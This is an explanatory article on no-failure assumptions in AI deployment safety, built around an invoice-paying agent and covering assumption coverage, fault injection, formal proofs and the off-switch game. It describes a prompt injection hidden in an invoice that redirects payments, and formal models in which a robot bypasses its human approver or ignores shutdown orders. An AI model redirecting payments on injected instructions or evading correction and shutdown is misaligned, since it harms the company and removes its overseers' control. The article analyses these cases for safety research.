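# No-failure assumptions in AI deployment analysis, and their extension to malfunction and compromise

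## What it means to assume that an AI system does not fail

A no-failure assumption is a premise, in a safety analysis, that some part of a system, its safeguards or its surroundings always works as intended. Engineers made such assumptions about aircraft, reactors and computer networks long before anyone made them about artificial intelligence, and they developed methods to weaken these assumptions. The assumptions matter for AI because developers usually show only that a system is safe provided that something else works, such as a filter or a human supervisor.

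Suppose a company gives its incoming invoices to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through other software. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, finds the supplier in the company's records and prepares a payment. An automatic checker compares the invoice with the supplier's past invoices and flags anything unusual. An employee approves or rejects the payment, and the agent sends approved payments to the bank. The finance manager has a switch that stops the agent.

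Most of these pieces are already on sale. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that drafts purchase invoices from emailed PDFs. A person must approve each draft before it goes further, and users can stop a task at any point. The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* reports that BILL, a US payments platform, has added a check for invoices that depart from a supplier's billing history and a panel for switching its AI tools on or off.

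### Five assumptions behind one conclusion

An analyst who concludes that the company will never pay the wrong account relies on five assumptions, each of which can be false while the other four are true.

The analyst assumes that the model does its task correctly, which means it copies the amount and bank details exactly and picks the right supplier. Microsoft warns customers that its agent's supplier matches can be inaccurate.

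The analyst also assumes that the world matches the description in the analysis. Microsoft designed its agent for standard invoices from known vendors and tells customers to keep their vendor records accurate. If the records are out of date, an agent that makes no mistake can still pay an account that the supplier has closed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, and that the evidence stays valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

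Another assumption is that safeguards fail independently. If the checker and the approver each miss one bad invoice in ten, and do so independently, one bad invoice in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same invoices, one in ten does. Citibank once wired out some $900 million by mistake, even though its procedure required three people to review the transaction. The payment software needed three settings to hold back the loan principal, and all three reviewers believed that one was enough, according to the court's findings as recounted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*. The bank did not win its appeal over about $500 million of the money until September 2022, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Safeguards can also lose their independence if one agent has permission to create vendors, approve invoices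 and release payments, because this undoes the separation of duties that finance departments rely on. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* ranks this risk above the model making up numbers.

The fourth assumption is that people respond in time. The approver reads what she approves, and the manager reaches the switch before the money has gone. The best recent evidence on approvers comes from programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study in support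 of its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so an accountant guarding her employer's money may well do better. The decline with repetition is harder to discount, because approving invoices is also repetitive.

The same counts suggest that the software and the testers did not fail independently. The automatic check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of the whole set. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Adding human review therefore cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components in multi-agent systems without evidence that they fail independently, and the warning applies equally to an automatic checker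 paired with a tired employee.

The last assumption is that nobody is attacking. An analyst who estimates only how often the agent misreads an invoice makes this assumption. It is a strange one for a payments department. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* reports that 76% of the US organisations in a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025.

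### Fault, error, failure, malfunction, compromise

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference. A *fault* is the actual or judged cause of an error. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

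Suppose a programmer wrote the agent's extraction routine so that it drops the last digit of unusually long account numbers. That is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months if no supplier has such a number. When an invoice arrives from a new foreign supplier with a long account number, the draft payment contains the wrong number, which is an error. The error leads to a failure of the company's payment process if the money goes to the wrong account, but not if the approver notices and corrects the number first.

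For Avižienis and colleagues, whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. The agent fails when it hands over a wrong draft, but that failure is a fault within the payment process as a whole, and the approver may still catch it. They also judge failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. A payment can therefore follow every written rule and still be a failure, if whoever wrote the rules forgot that suppliers merge and change banks.

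A *malfunction* is a failure that nobody intended, like the payment with the missing digit. A *compromise* is a state in which an attacker controls or has altered part of the system. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, gives an example close to the invoice agent. An attacker hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice, and the AI assistant that processes it replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the hidden instruction is an attack, which is a malicious external fault, and it needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external one cause harm. Here, the vulnerability is that the model may treat text in a document as a command. Once the model does so, the agent is compromised. The attacker's number in the draft is the error,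 and the failure occurs when the bank pays.

A compromise can also last for weeks without any failure. An attacker who has altered the agent's stored instructions can wait for a large bill. Unlike a fault that drops a digit on whichever invoice triggers it, an attacker can also choose an invoice for an ordinary amount from a familiar supplier, which a comparison with past bills is least likely to flag.

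### How badly a part may behave

Malfunction and compromise differ in their cause. Whatever the cause, analysts also need to specify what a failed component might do. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, describes the range of possibilities. In a *crash failure*, a component stops responding and does nothing until someone restarts it. In an *arbitrary failure*, also called a Byzantine failure, the component may do anything, including showing different symptoms to different observers.

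Microsoft explains in its documentation for a preview version of its agent that the agent stops and notifies users if it loses access to the mailbox or cannot reach the language model. This is close to a crash failure, although a crashed component often gives no notice. Bills go unpaid and suppliers complain, but no money goes to the wrong account. In an arbitrary failure, the invoice agent could show the approver the supplier's correct account and send the bank a different one. The approver and the bank would each see a plausible message and have no reason to object.

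A design that withstands arbitrary failures also withstands crashes, since a part that can fail in any way might simply stop. But it can survive fewer failures than a design built only for crashes. Rushby compares two ways of organising four redundant computers. One withstands a single fault of any kind but fails after two crashes. The other withstands up to three crashes but fails at the first arbitrary failure. Whether it is safer to assume the worst about every part therefore depends on which failures occur.

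A designer can sometimes restrict what a failed part can do. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs who move approval outside the AI and tie it to the exact amount, recipient and account. If the bank refuses any payment that differs from the approved one, an agent that misbehaves after approval can delay a payment but cannot redirect it. This protection begins only once the payment is approved. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tests attacks on Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, similarly reports that the protocol's cryptographic authorisations protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it.

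### Why analysts idealise, and where it goes wrong

There are good reasons to assume that parts of a system do not fail. The agent, the checker, the approver and the switch can each work or fail, which makes sixteen combinations, and if a failed part may do anything, nobody can list all the cases. Assuming that three of the four work leaves a problem that a person can solve.

Assuming that an AI system does not fail also lets an analyst examine other parts of a deployment separately. For example, an auditor checking whether a company's approval rules are sound can suppose that the agent reads every invoice perfectly, then ask whether the company would still pay for goods that never arrived. If it would, the rules need work, because a better model would not prevent those payments.

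Analysing the idealised case can also be enough to rule out a design. Suppose that transfers become final within a minute and the finance manager sees a list of payments each evening. Even if the stop switch never jams and she presses it as soon as she sees the list, it cannot recover a misdirected payment. It might protect the next day's payments, but we can tell without estimating the switch's reliability that it does not protect the first one.

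If an analysis finds a problem while assuming that nothing fails, the problem usually remains when failures are included, though not always, since an agent that has crashed pays no fraudulent bills. A favorable finding does not automatically carry over. For example, "The company pays no wrong account if the checker works" is a conditional result, but the condition tends to get lost between the technical appendix and the summary for the board. The board then hears a claim about every day of the year, when the analyst has covered only the days on which the checker works. The result's value depends on how likely the assumption is to hold in the real system, a probability that engineers call assumption coverage.

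Microsoft's safety note for its agent contains an unconditional claim and a conditional one in consecutive sentences. Microsoft first writes that the agent "never performs severe or irreversible actions", then that it makes no permanent changes to financial data without explicit human approval. Microsoft is open about this condition and repeatedly tells customers to review the drafts. But a buyer who remembers only the "never" will overlook that it depends on his own staff. If those staff behave like Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt, the approval step is weak support for the unconditional claim.

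Assumptions also differ in how visible they are. A *stated* assumption is one the analyst has written down, such as "the checker flags every change of bank details", so readers know what to test. It can still stop being true without anyone noticing. For example, Microsoft lets users skip an automatic email verification step for faster processing, and an assessment that relied on that step would no longer apply to customers who skip it.

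A *tacit* assumption is one that an argument depends on but nobody wrote down. Citibank's procedure, for example, depended on at least one of three people understanding the payment software. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and say the acceptance may be implicit, "even unthinking". They suggest measuring one system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures. An analyst can therefore look for tacit assumptions by supposing each part in turn to be wrong, and marking every place where the design does nothing to tolerate the error. In the invoice example, this would quickly identify the supplier list if the agent, the checker and the approver all consult it and nobody checks the list itself.

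An *excluded* possibility is one that the analyst names and leaves out of scope, as in "this assessment does not consider fraud by the company's own staff". Some exclusion is unavoidable. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations of fault characteristics and expect whoever specifies a system to choose which to cover, though they point out that the choice can itself be a fault. Exclusion becomes a problem when someone adds up the risks, because staff fraud then counts as zero, as if someone had shown that it could not happen.

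Analysts can relax a no-failure assumption by degrees. The smallest change is to keep the assumption and assign it a probability. They can then allow for mistakes by the person at the off-switch and errors in the machine's goal, and ask how much testing can reveal about rare failures. They can also allow for several safeguards failing from one shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failure, and look for harm that arises while every part works and people serve as the backup. Next, they can consider an attacker who chooses how the system fails. The assumptions that remain belong in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators have to plan for the failures that no design covered.

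## What a guarantee is worth when its assumptions may be false

An analyst who has shown that a company pays no wrong account while its checker works still has to estimate how the company does over a whole year, including the days when the checker is down. The standard way to do this comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates a formula that he first published in 1992:

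Pr(property holds) = Pr(property holds, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

X is the assumption, or set of assumptions, behind the analysis. The property is whatever the analyst wants to show, such as "the company pays no wrong account today". The first factor is the probability that the property holds if X is true, and a mathematical proof makes it 1. The second factor, Pr(X), is the assumption coverage, the probability that X is true of the real system. The last term, ε, is the probability that X is false and the property holds anyway.

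Suppose that the company gets through 99.99% of days without a wrong payment when the checker works, and that the checker works on 98% of days. The product is 97.99%. Suppose also that no bad invoice arrives on 95% of the days when the checker is down. Then ε is 95% of 2%, or 1.9%. Adding this to the product shows that the company gets through 99.89% of all days without a wrong payment.

A cautious analyst would still claim only 97.99%. The other 1.9% is luck, and her analysis doesn't cover it because she assumed that the checker works. She could study the days when it is down, but that would be a new analysis with a weaker assumption. That luck also depends on bad invoices arriving independently of whether the checker is working, and a fraudster who learns that it is down will send his invoice that day.

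Without ε, she can't claim a figure higher than the coverage. If she replaces her 99.99% with a perfect proof, her claim rises from 97.99% to 98%. If she leaves the analysis alone and gets the checker to work on 99% of days, it rises to 98.99%.

### Weaker assumptions need more parts

If one assumption implies another, the implied one is at least as likely to be true. Powell uses this to rank assumptions about failure. "No component fails" is the strongest and the least likely to hold. It implies "components fail only by crashing", which is weaker. "Components may fail in any way" is the weakest, and since it rules nothing out, its coverage is 100%.

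Assuming less makes the problem harder. Suppose a computer sends a question to a second computer and waits. If the network delivers every message within Δ, and a working computer always answers within σ, then the second computer must have failed if no reply arrives within 2Δ + σ. Without such limits, the first computer cannot tell whether the second has failed or is just slow, and Powell notes that no deterministic method can then guarantee that a group of computers reaches agreement.

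A guarantee that rests on weaker assumptions also requires more hardware. Two units are enough to survive one crash, because the other keeps running. Surviving one arbitrary failure takes four, because the three working units have to agree even if the faulty one sends each of them a different message.

Powell's numerical example shows when the extra hardware is worth having. Each unit fails once in five years (about 43,800 hours) on average, and a mission lasts ten hours, so the chance that a given unit fails during a mission, q, is about 2.3 in 10,000. The share of failures that are crashes, p, is coverage in Powell's original sense. Freiling and Armknecht's *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* describes this coverage as a probability conditional on the component having failed, which differs from the probability that the assumption holds throughout a mission. With two units and p at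 99%, the assumption that units fail only by crashing holds throughout 99.9995% of missions, because most missions have no failures.

The two-unit design fails if either unit fails in some way other than crashing, which has a probability of about 2q(1−p), or if both units crash, which adds about q². The four-unit design fails if any two units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6q². These approximations assume that q is small and that units fail independently. They agree with the failure rates in Powell's model, where the first failure among four units occurs at four times the single-unit rate and the second at three times the single-unit rate. Over a short mission, this gives 4q × 3q ÷ 2, or 6q².

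The smaller design is better when 2q(1−p) + q² is less than 6q². That requires 1−p to be below 2.5q, so p must exceed about 99.94%. The table uses the same approximations to give system failures per ten million missions for several values of p. A single computer would fail about 2,300 times in that many missions.

| Share of failures that are crashes (p) | Two units (survive one crash) | Three units (survive two crashes) | Four units (survive one arbitrary failure) |
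|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46 | 68 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 5.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.0001 | 3.1 |

An analyst who took the crash assumption for granted would look only at the bottom row and choose three units. If p is actually 99%, that design fails more than twenty times as often as the four-unit one. It also fails more often than the two-unit design, because the third unit adds another chance of a failure nobody planned for. The third unit helps only when p is above about 99.98%. Caution can also reduce dependability, since four units that can survive any single failure do about six times worse than two units that really do only crash. Powell concludes that permissive assumptions have higher coverage but do not necessarily make a system more dependable.

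A designer can also try to make a strong assumption true. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. In the four-unit version, its designers allow for arbitrary failures. In the three-unit version, they add authentication codes to the messages. In the two-unit version, they assume that units fail only by crashing, and rely on each unit to check itself and stop when something is wrong. Someone then has to find out how often the self-check works.

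### Estimating coverage by breaking things

Nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether p is 99.9% or 99.99%, so engineers estimate it through *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce faults into a working system and count how often its protections work. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) applies this method to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant network for factories and businesses. Each of its four computers had a controller that was supposed to detect its own faults and take the computer off the network, so that a hardware fault would look like a crash to the other computers.

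The team forced electrical signals to zero or one on the pins of 86 chips in one controller, up to three pins at a time, and checked whether the other computers still exchanged messages correctly. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. In a typical series, 93% of the injected faults caused an error. The team did not count the other faults because they never tested the protections.

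An early version of the system tolerated only 85% of the faults that caused errors. In the other cases, one bad controller disconnected healthy computers from the network. The developers used the results to debug the software and built a controller with duplicated circuits to improve its self-checking. In the best version, 18 of 4,019 such faults got past the protections, a coverage of 99.55% (95% confidence interval 99.34% to 99.70%).

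Small differences in coverage matter a great deal. Arlat and colleagues used their estimates of coverage to predict how much longer the network would run before its first failure than a single computer would. Their best estimate was 2,000 times longer, on the optimistic assumption that the network could lose two computers at once and keep running. Because coverage was uncertain, the prediction ranged from 800 to 4,000 times.

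Fault injection estimates what happens once a fault is present, but how often faults occur has to come from another source, such as maintenance records. Its estimates also apply only to the kinds of fault that the team injected. Forcing a pin to zero, for example, imitates a damaged chip but not a mistake in the specification that all four controllers share. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling the injected faults from those that engineers expect in operation, which requires somebody to write down what to expect and leaves out any fault that nobody has thought of.

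Engineers are not always right about what to leave out. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* cites Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher who studied accidents and concluded that almost all of them resulted from someone misjudging how likely something was. Designers may dismiss a failure as "not credible" even though it can happen far more often than the requirements allow.

Coverage is even harder to estimate when there is an attacker. In their report on a discussion between safety and security researchers, Freiling and Armknecht observe that engineers can often measure a component's failure rate, and that the protection they choose does not change how well their assumption holds. An assumption about attackers usually comes from an expert, can become false without warning, and depends on the defence, because attackers respond to it.

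In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. This was fault injection applied to people, and it gives a coverage estimate for an approval step. The invoice company could get its own estimate by adding altered invoices to the approver's queue, but this would only measure how well she catches the alterations the company thought to try.

### Proofs about software

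A valid proof raises the first factor in Powell's formula to 1, so if a proven system still violates the property, at least one of the assumptions was false. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several computers and came with a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification.

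The proofs assumed that the specification described what users want and that the verification tools worked. They also relied on the *shim layer*, the unproven code that connects the proven program to the network and the disk. The researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that imitates awkward but legitimate behaviour in the program's environment, such as duplicated network packets and half-finished disk writes.

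They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They spent more than eight months looking and found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A second copy of an old update could therefore overwrite newer data. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers correctly answered that the data stays consistent if the communication properties in their formal model hold, but they did not address how likely those properties are to hold in practice.

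In Verdi, one computer could crash with a memory error if another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashed came from the proven part of the program, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The bugs in IronFleet's tools are more unsettling because a user could have seen a report of successful verification when none had taken place. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for a program containing a plainly false statement. The copy of the proof-searching program that came with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

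IronFleet's specification also omitted a requirement that each request take effect exactly once. The program filtered out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug because they did not understand the guarantee to include that requirement, though someone using the program to process payments might have expected it to rule out duplicates.

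Proofs are still useful. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing bug counts directly, since the unverified systems had many more features and users. Still, proof seems to have removed the kind of error the developers used it to prevent.

The 16 bugs do not give a coverage figure either, because nobody measured how often their triggers occur in use. Their location is more informative, since most were at the boundary between proven and unproven parts, in components of typically a few hundred lines. The researchers' testing kit for that boundary detected 13 of the 16. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproven components, had no shim-layer bugs. Developers can therefore turn some assumptions into theorems by proving more of the software, though they still have to trust the specification and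 the machine the software runs on.

### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods for giving AI systems similar guarantees. The methods have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model", or at least a bound on the probability that it does. The paper argues that testing alone cannot support strong claims about advanced AI, because it relies on test conditions resembling the conditions of use.

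The proposal includes a formula close to Powell's product. If the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe over n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1−δ)ⁿ. The proof contributes a factor of 1, and the coverage is (1−δ)ⁿ. For a proof over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% if δ is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if δ is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends on how well anyone can establish δ.

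Critics have focused on this point. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to roughly 40%.

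Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any method for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the beliefs down, but it does not show that anyone can write down enough of them, accurately enough, for the proof to be worth much. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the system would only need to understand one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety would have to cover all of them.

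Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, gives a better reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model can be accurate without being exact. If it contains only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, a proof can use that claim without anyone predicting the temperature. The model has to allow for everything that can happen, and it may allow for more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by listing possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them.

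Powell's trade-off also applies here. A model in which people may do anything covers all real behaviour, but hardly any useful property can be proved in it. If the modeller restricts what people may do, someone has to show that real people stay within those restrictions.

For some tasks, a designer can avoid most of this by choosing a different property to prove. Dickson argues that for a machine that makes DNA, proving a sequence harmless would require simulating human bodies for years. The most advanced simulation he cites covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, replies in a comment on Ammann's post that nobody needs such a simulation. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and a gatekeeper program could stop the machine from making anything else. The proof would then cover the gatekeeper, though it would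 still depend on the board's judgement and on nobody tampering with the machine. Those assumptions are much easier to examine than a model of human biology.

The invoice company could do the same with its payments. It might prove that no payment order goes out for an account that isn't on an approved list, whatever the language model does. The same method could not prove that the list contains no fraudsters.

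An approved list helps less when the danger is what a system might persuade people to do. Ammann means the approach to cover systems that could exploit human psychology, among others. One commenter on her post asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible and still narrow enough to prove anything useful.

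He likes the supporters' plan to monitor the system while it runs, but adds that monitoring would be pointless if they really had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee". When a proof depends on a world model that may be wrong, it makes sense to watch for observations that contradict the model. If any appear, Ammann proposes switching to a trusted backup or turning the AI off. The safety claim then depends partly on the monitor detecting the contradiction in time, which engineers can at least test by fault injection.

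Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that less than a year had passed since the proposal, and that projects funded by the British research agency ARIA and others should serve as tests. Omohundro expects AI systems to make proofs much easier to produce. That would help with software such as the shim layers, where Fonseca and colleagues attribute five of the eleven bugs to communication code that developers could verify. It would help much less with a model of how people behave, because making a proof easier to produce provides no evidence that the model is true.

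## The off-switch game with human error and a wrong reward function

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a model small enough to solve by hand to study when a robot that can disable its own off switch has a reason to leave it alone. Their basic result assumes that the human supervising the robot never makes a mistake, that the robot has the same goal as the human, and that the switch works. They and later researchers then dropped several of these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

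In the game, the robot has one possible action, which is worth U to the human. U may be negative. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down completely, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0. The robot chooses the option it expects to be best for her.

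### Why deferring is never worse

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so she gets max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U, so it values deferring at E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over its beliefs. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much as acting, which is worth E[U], and switching off, which is worth 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

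Suppose the robot is the invoice agent and the action is an unusual payment. The payment has a 0.9 probability of keeping a good supplier, which is worth +6, and a 0.1 probability of going to a fraudster, which is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4. Deferring to the approver is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, since she stops the bad payments. The difference of 1.0 is the expected loss she prevents.

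This argument holds only if her choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning, which might also switch a robot off, but regardless of U. If the payment goes ahead with the same probability p whether it is good or bad, deferring is worth only 4.4p, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Real supervisors are less reliable than a perfect human but more reliable than lightning that happens to trip the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

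Suppose the approver makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the payment is good or bad. Good payments contribute 0.9 × 6 × (1 − e), and bad ones that she lets through subtract 0.1 × 10 × e, so deferring is worth 5.4 − 6.4e. When e exceeds 1/6.4, or about 16%, this falls below 4.4, the value of paying without asking, and the robot pays without asking.

The robot acts on its own estimate of the human's error rate e, and that estimate may be wrong. If she actually errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5.08, but a robot that estimates her error rate at 20% will still bypass her.

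The expected payoff changes smoothly at the threshold, because acting and deferring are worth the same there, but the number of bad payments that go through jumps about sixfold. Just below the threshold, the approver lets through about 16% of the bad payments, so 1.6% of all proposed payments go to fraudsters. Just above it, the robot pays everything, so 10% go to fraudsters. On average, the company makes up for this loss because good payments are no longer wrongly refused, but the jump would matter to an analyst who cares about fraud.

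Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave a more general treatment. They replace the fallible human with a rational one whose goals are random. With some probability she wants what the real human wants, and otherwise she wants the exact opposite. Since she has only two choices, every mistake amounts to picking the worse one, so this covers mistakes of any origin. The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. In words, the value of deferring is

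P(good) × P(she approves, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves, if bad) × average loss

(The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in the last term, but the final line of its proof agrees with this version.)

In the payment example, it matters which kind of mistake the approver makes. Each percentage point of wrong refusals lowers the value of deferring by 0.054, while each point of wrong approvals lowers it by only 0.01. If she never approves a bad payment, the robot stops deferring once she refuses more than 18.5% of good ones. If she never refuses a good payment, the robot has a reason to defer as long as she catches any bad ones.

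A robot may therefore defer to someone who offers almost no protection. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If an approver missed the same share of bad payments and never refused a good one, deferring to her would be worth 4.54, and the robot would still ask her. Fraudsters would then receive 8.6% of all payments instead of 10%. If she also refused more than about 2.5% of the good payments, the robot would stop asking.

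The five numbers in Wängberg and colleagues' formula are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the stakes, although they present the formula as valid for any pattern of human error. Suppose that half the bad actions cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 19, and that the human approves all the small ones and none of the large ones. The average loss across all bad actions is 10, so the formula counts a loss of 10 for each bad action she approves, when the real loss is 1.

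Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had considered a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She approves an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so she is almost always right when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when β is very large. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ defers to her exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Doubling β therefore halves the range of means for which the robot defers, and halving σ divides it by four.

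This is a problem for robots that learn. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, suspect that robots which keep updating on a fallible supervisor's decisions will eventually become certain of what she wants and stop deferring to her. They leave this hypothesis to future work, but the threshold makes it plausible because learning shrinks σ without reducing her β. A designer can't simply keep the robot very uncertain, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants lowers the value it produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

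The game also assumes a single round and no penalty for asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) questions both assumptions. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot works out a person's goals from her behaviour. In a longer game, a robot that lets itself be switched off gives up everything it could have learned or done later. In the payment example, asking a perfect approver adds 1.0, so the robot stops asking if the penalty for an interruption is more than 1.0. If the approver errs 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.36 is enough to make it stop asking.

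### A mistake in the robot's reward function

So far the robot has been unsure about the human's wishes but right about how those wishes relate to its actions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if a programmer gets that relation wrong.

In this game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the robot updates its belief about θ, then decides for itself. A robot with a correct reward function follows good advice and earns 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5.

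Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ instead. The result is 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even with the best possible advice, the game is now worth −1.05. If the chance of a sign error is q, the game is worth 1.5 − 25.5q, so she would be better off without the robot once q is above about 6%.

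The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still treats the human's advice as evidence. But it is uncertain only about the value of θ, not about the formula that uses θ. Under the wrong formula, no value of θ makes the safe action better, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice. Carey explains that the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply here because it requires the robot to draw correct conclusions about θ from what it observes.

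Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey gives the human a chance to order a shutdown after the robot has started the risky action. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it assumes the human has made a mistake and continues.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can recommend the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the robot takes the other path. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she can press the button, it does, and the expected value is negative again.

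Carey tries two ways of making the robot willing to stay within reach of the shutdown button. One is to give it a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and does nothing useful. The other is to give it, once it has reached the button, exactly the reward it expected from continuing. This makes the robot indifferent to shutdown, so small differences in reward along the way determine what it does. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but if it gains slightly from avoiding the button, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it does so and the human can lose 50.

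A trial period may not reveal the error. Carey considers an earlier proposal in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, checks whether its model predicted the human's orders, and acts independently only if the predictions were good. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when acting on its own. If the human orders the good action every time during the trial, all the robot's predictions count as correct, and after the trial it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was to shut down, the robot then ignores orders to shut down.

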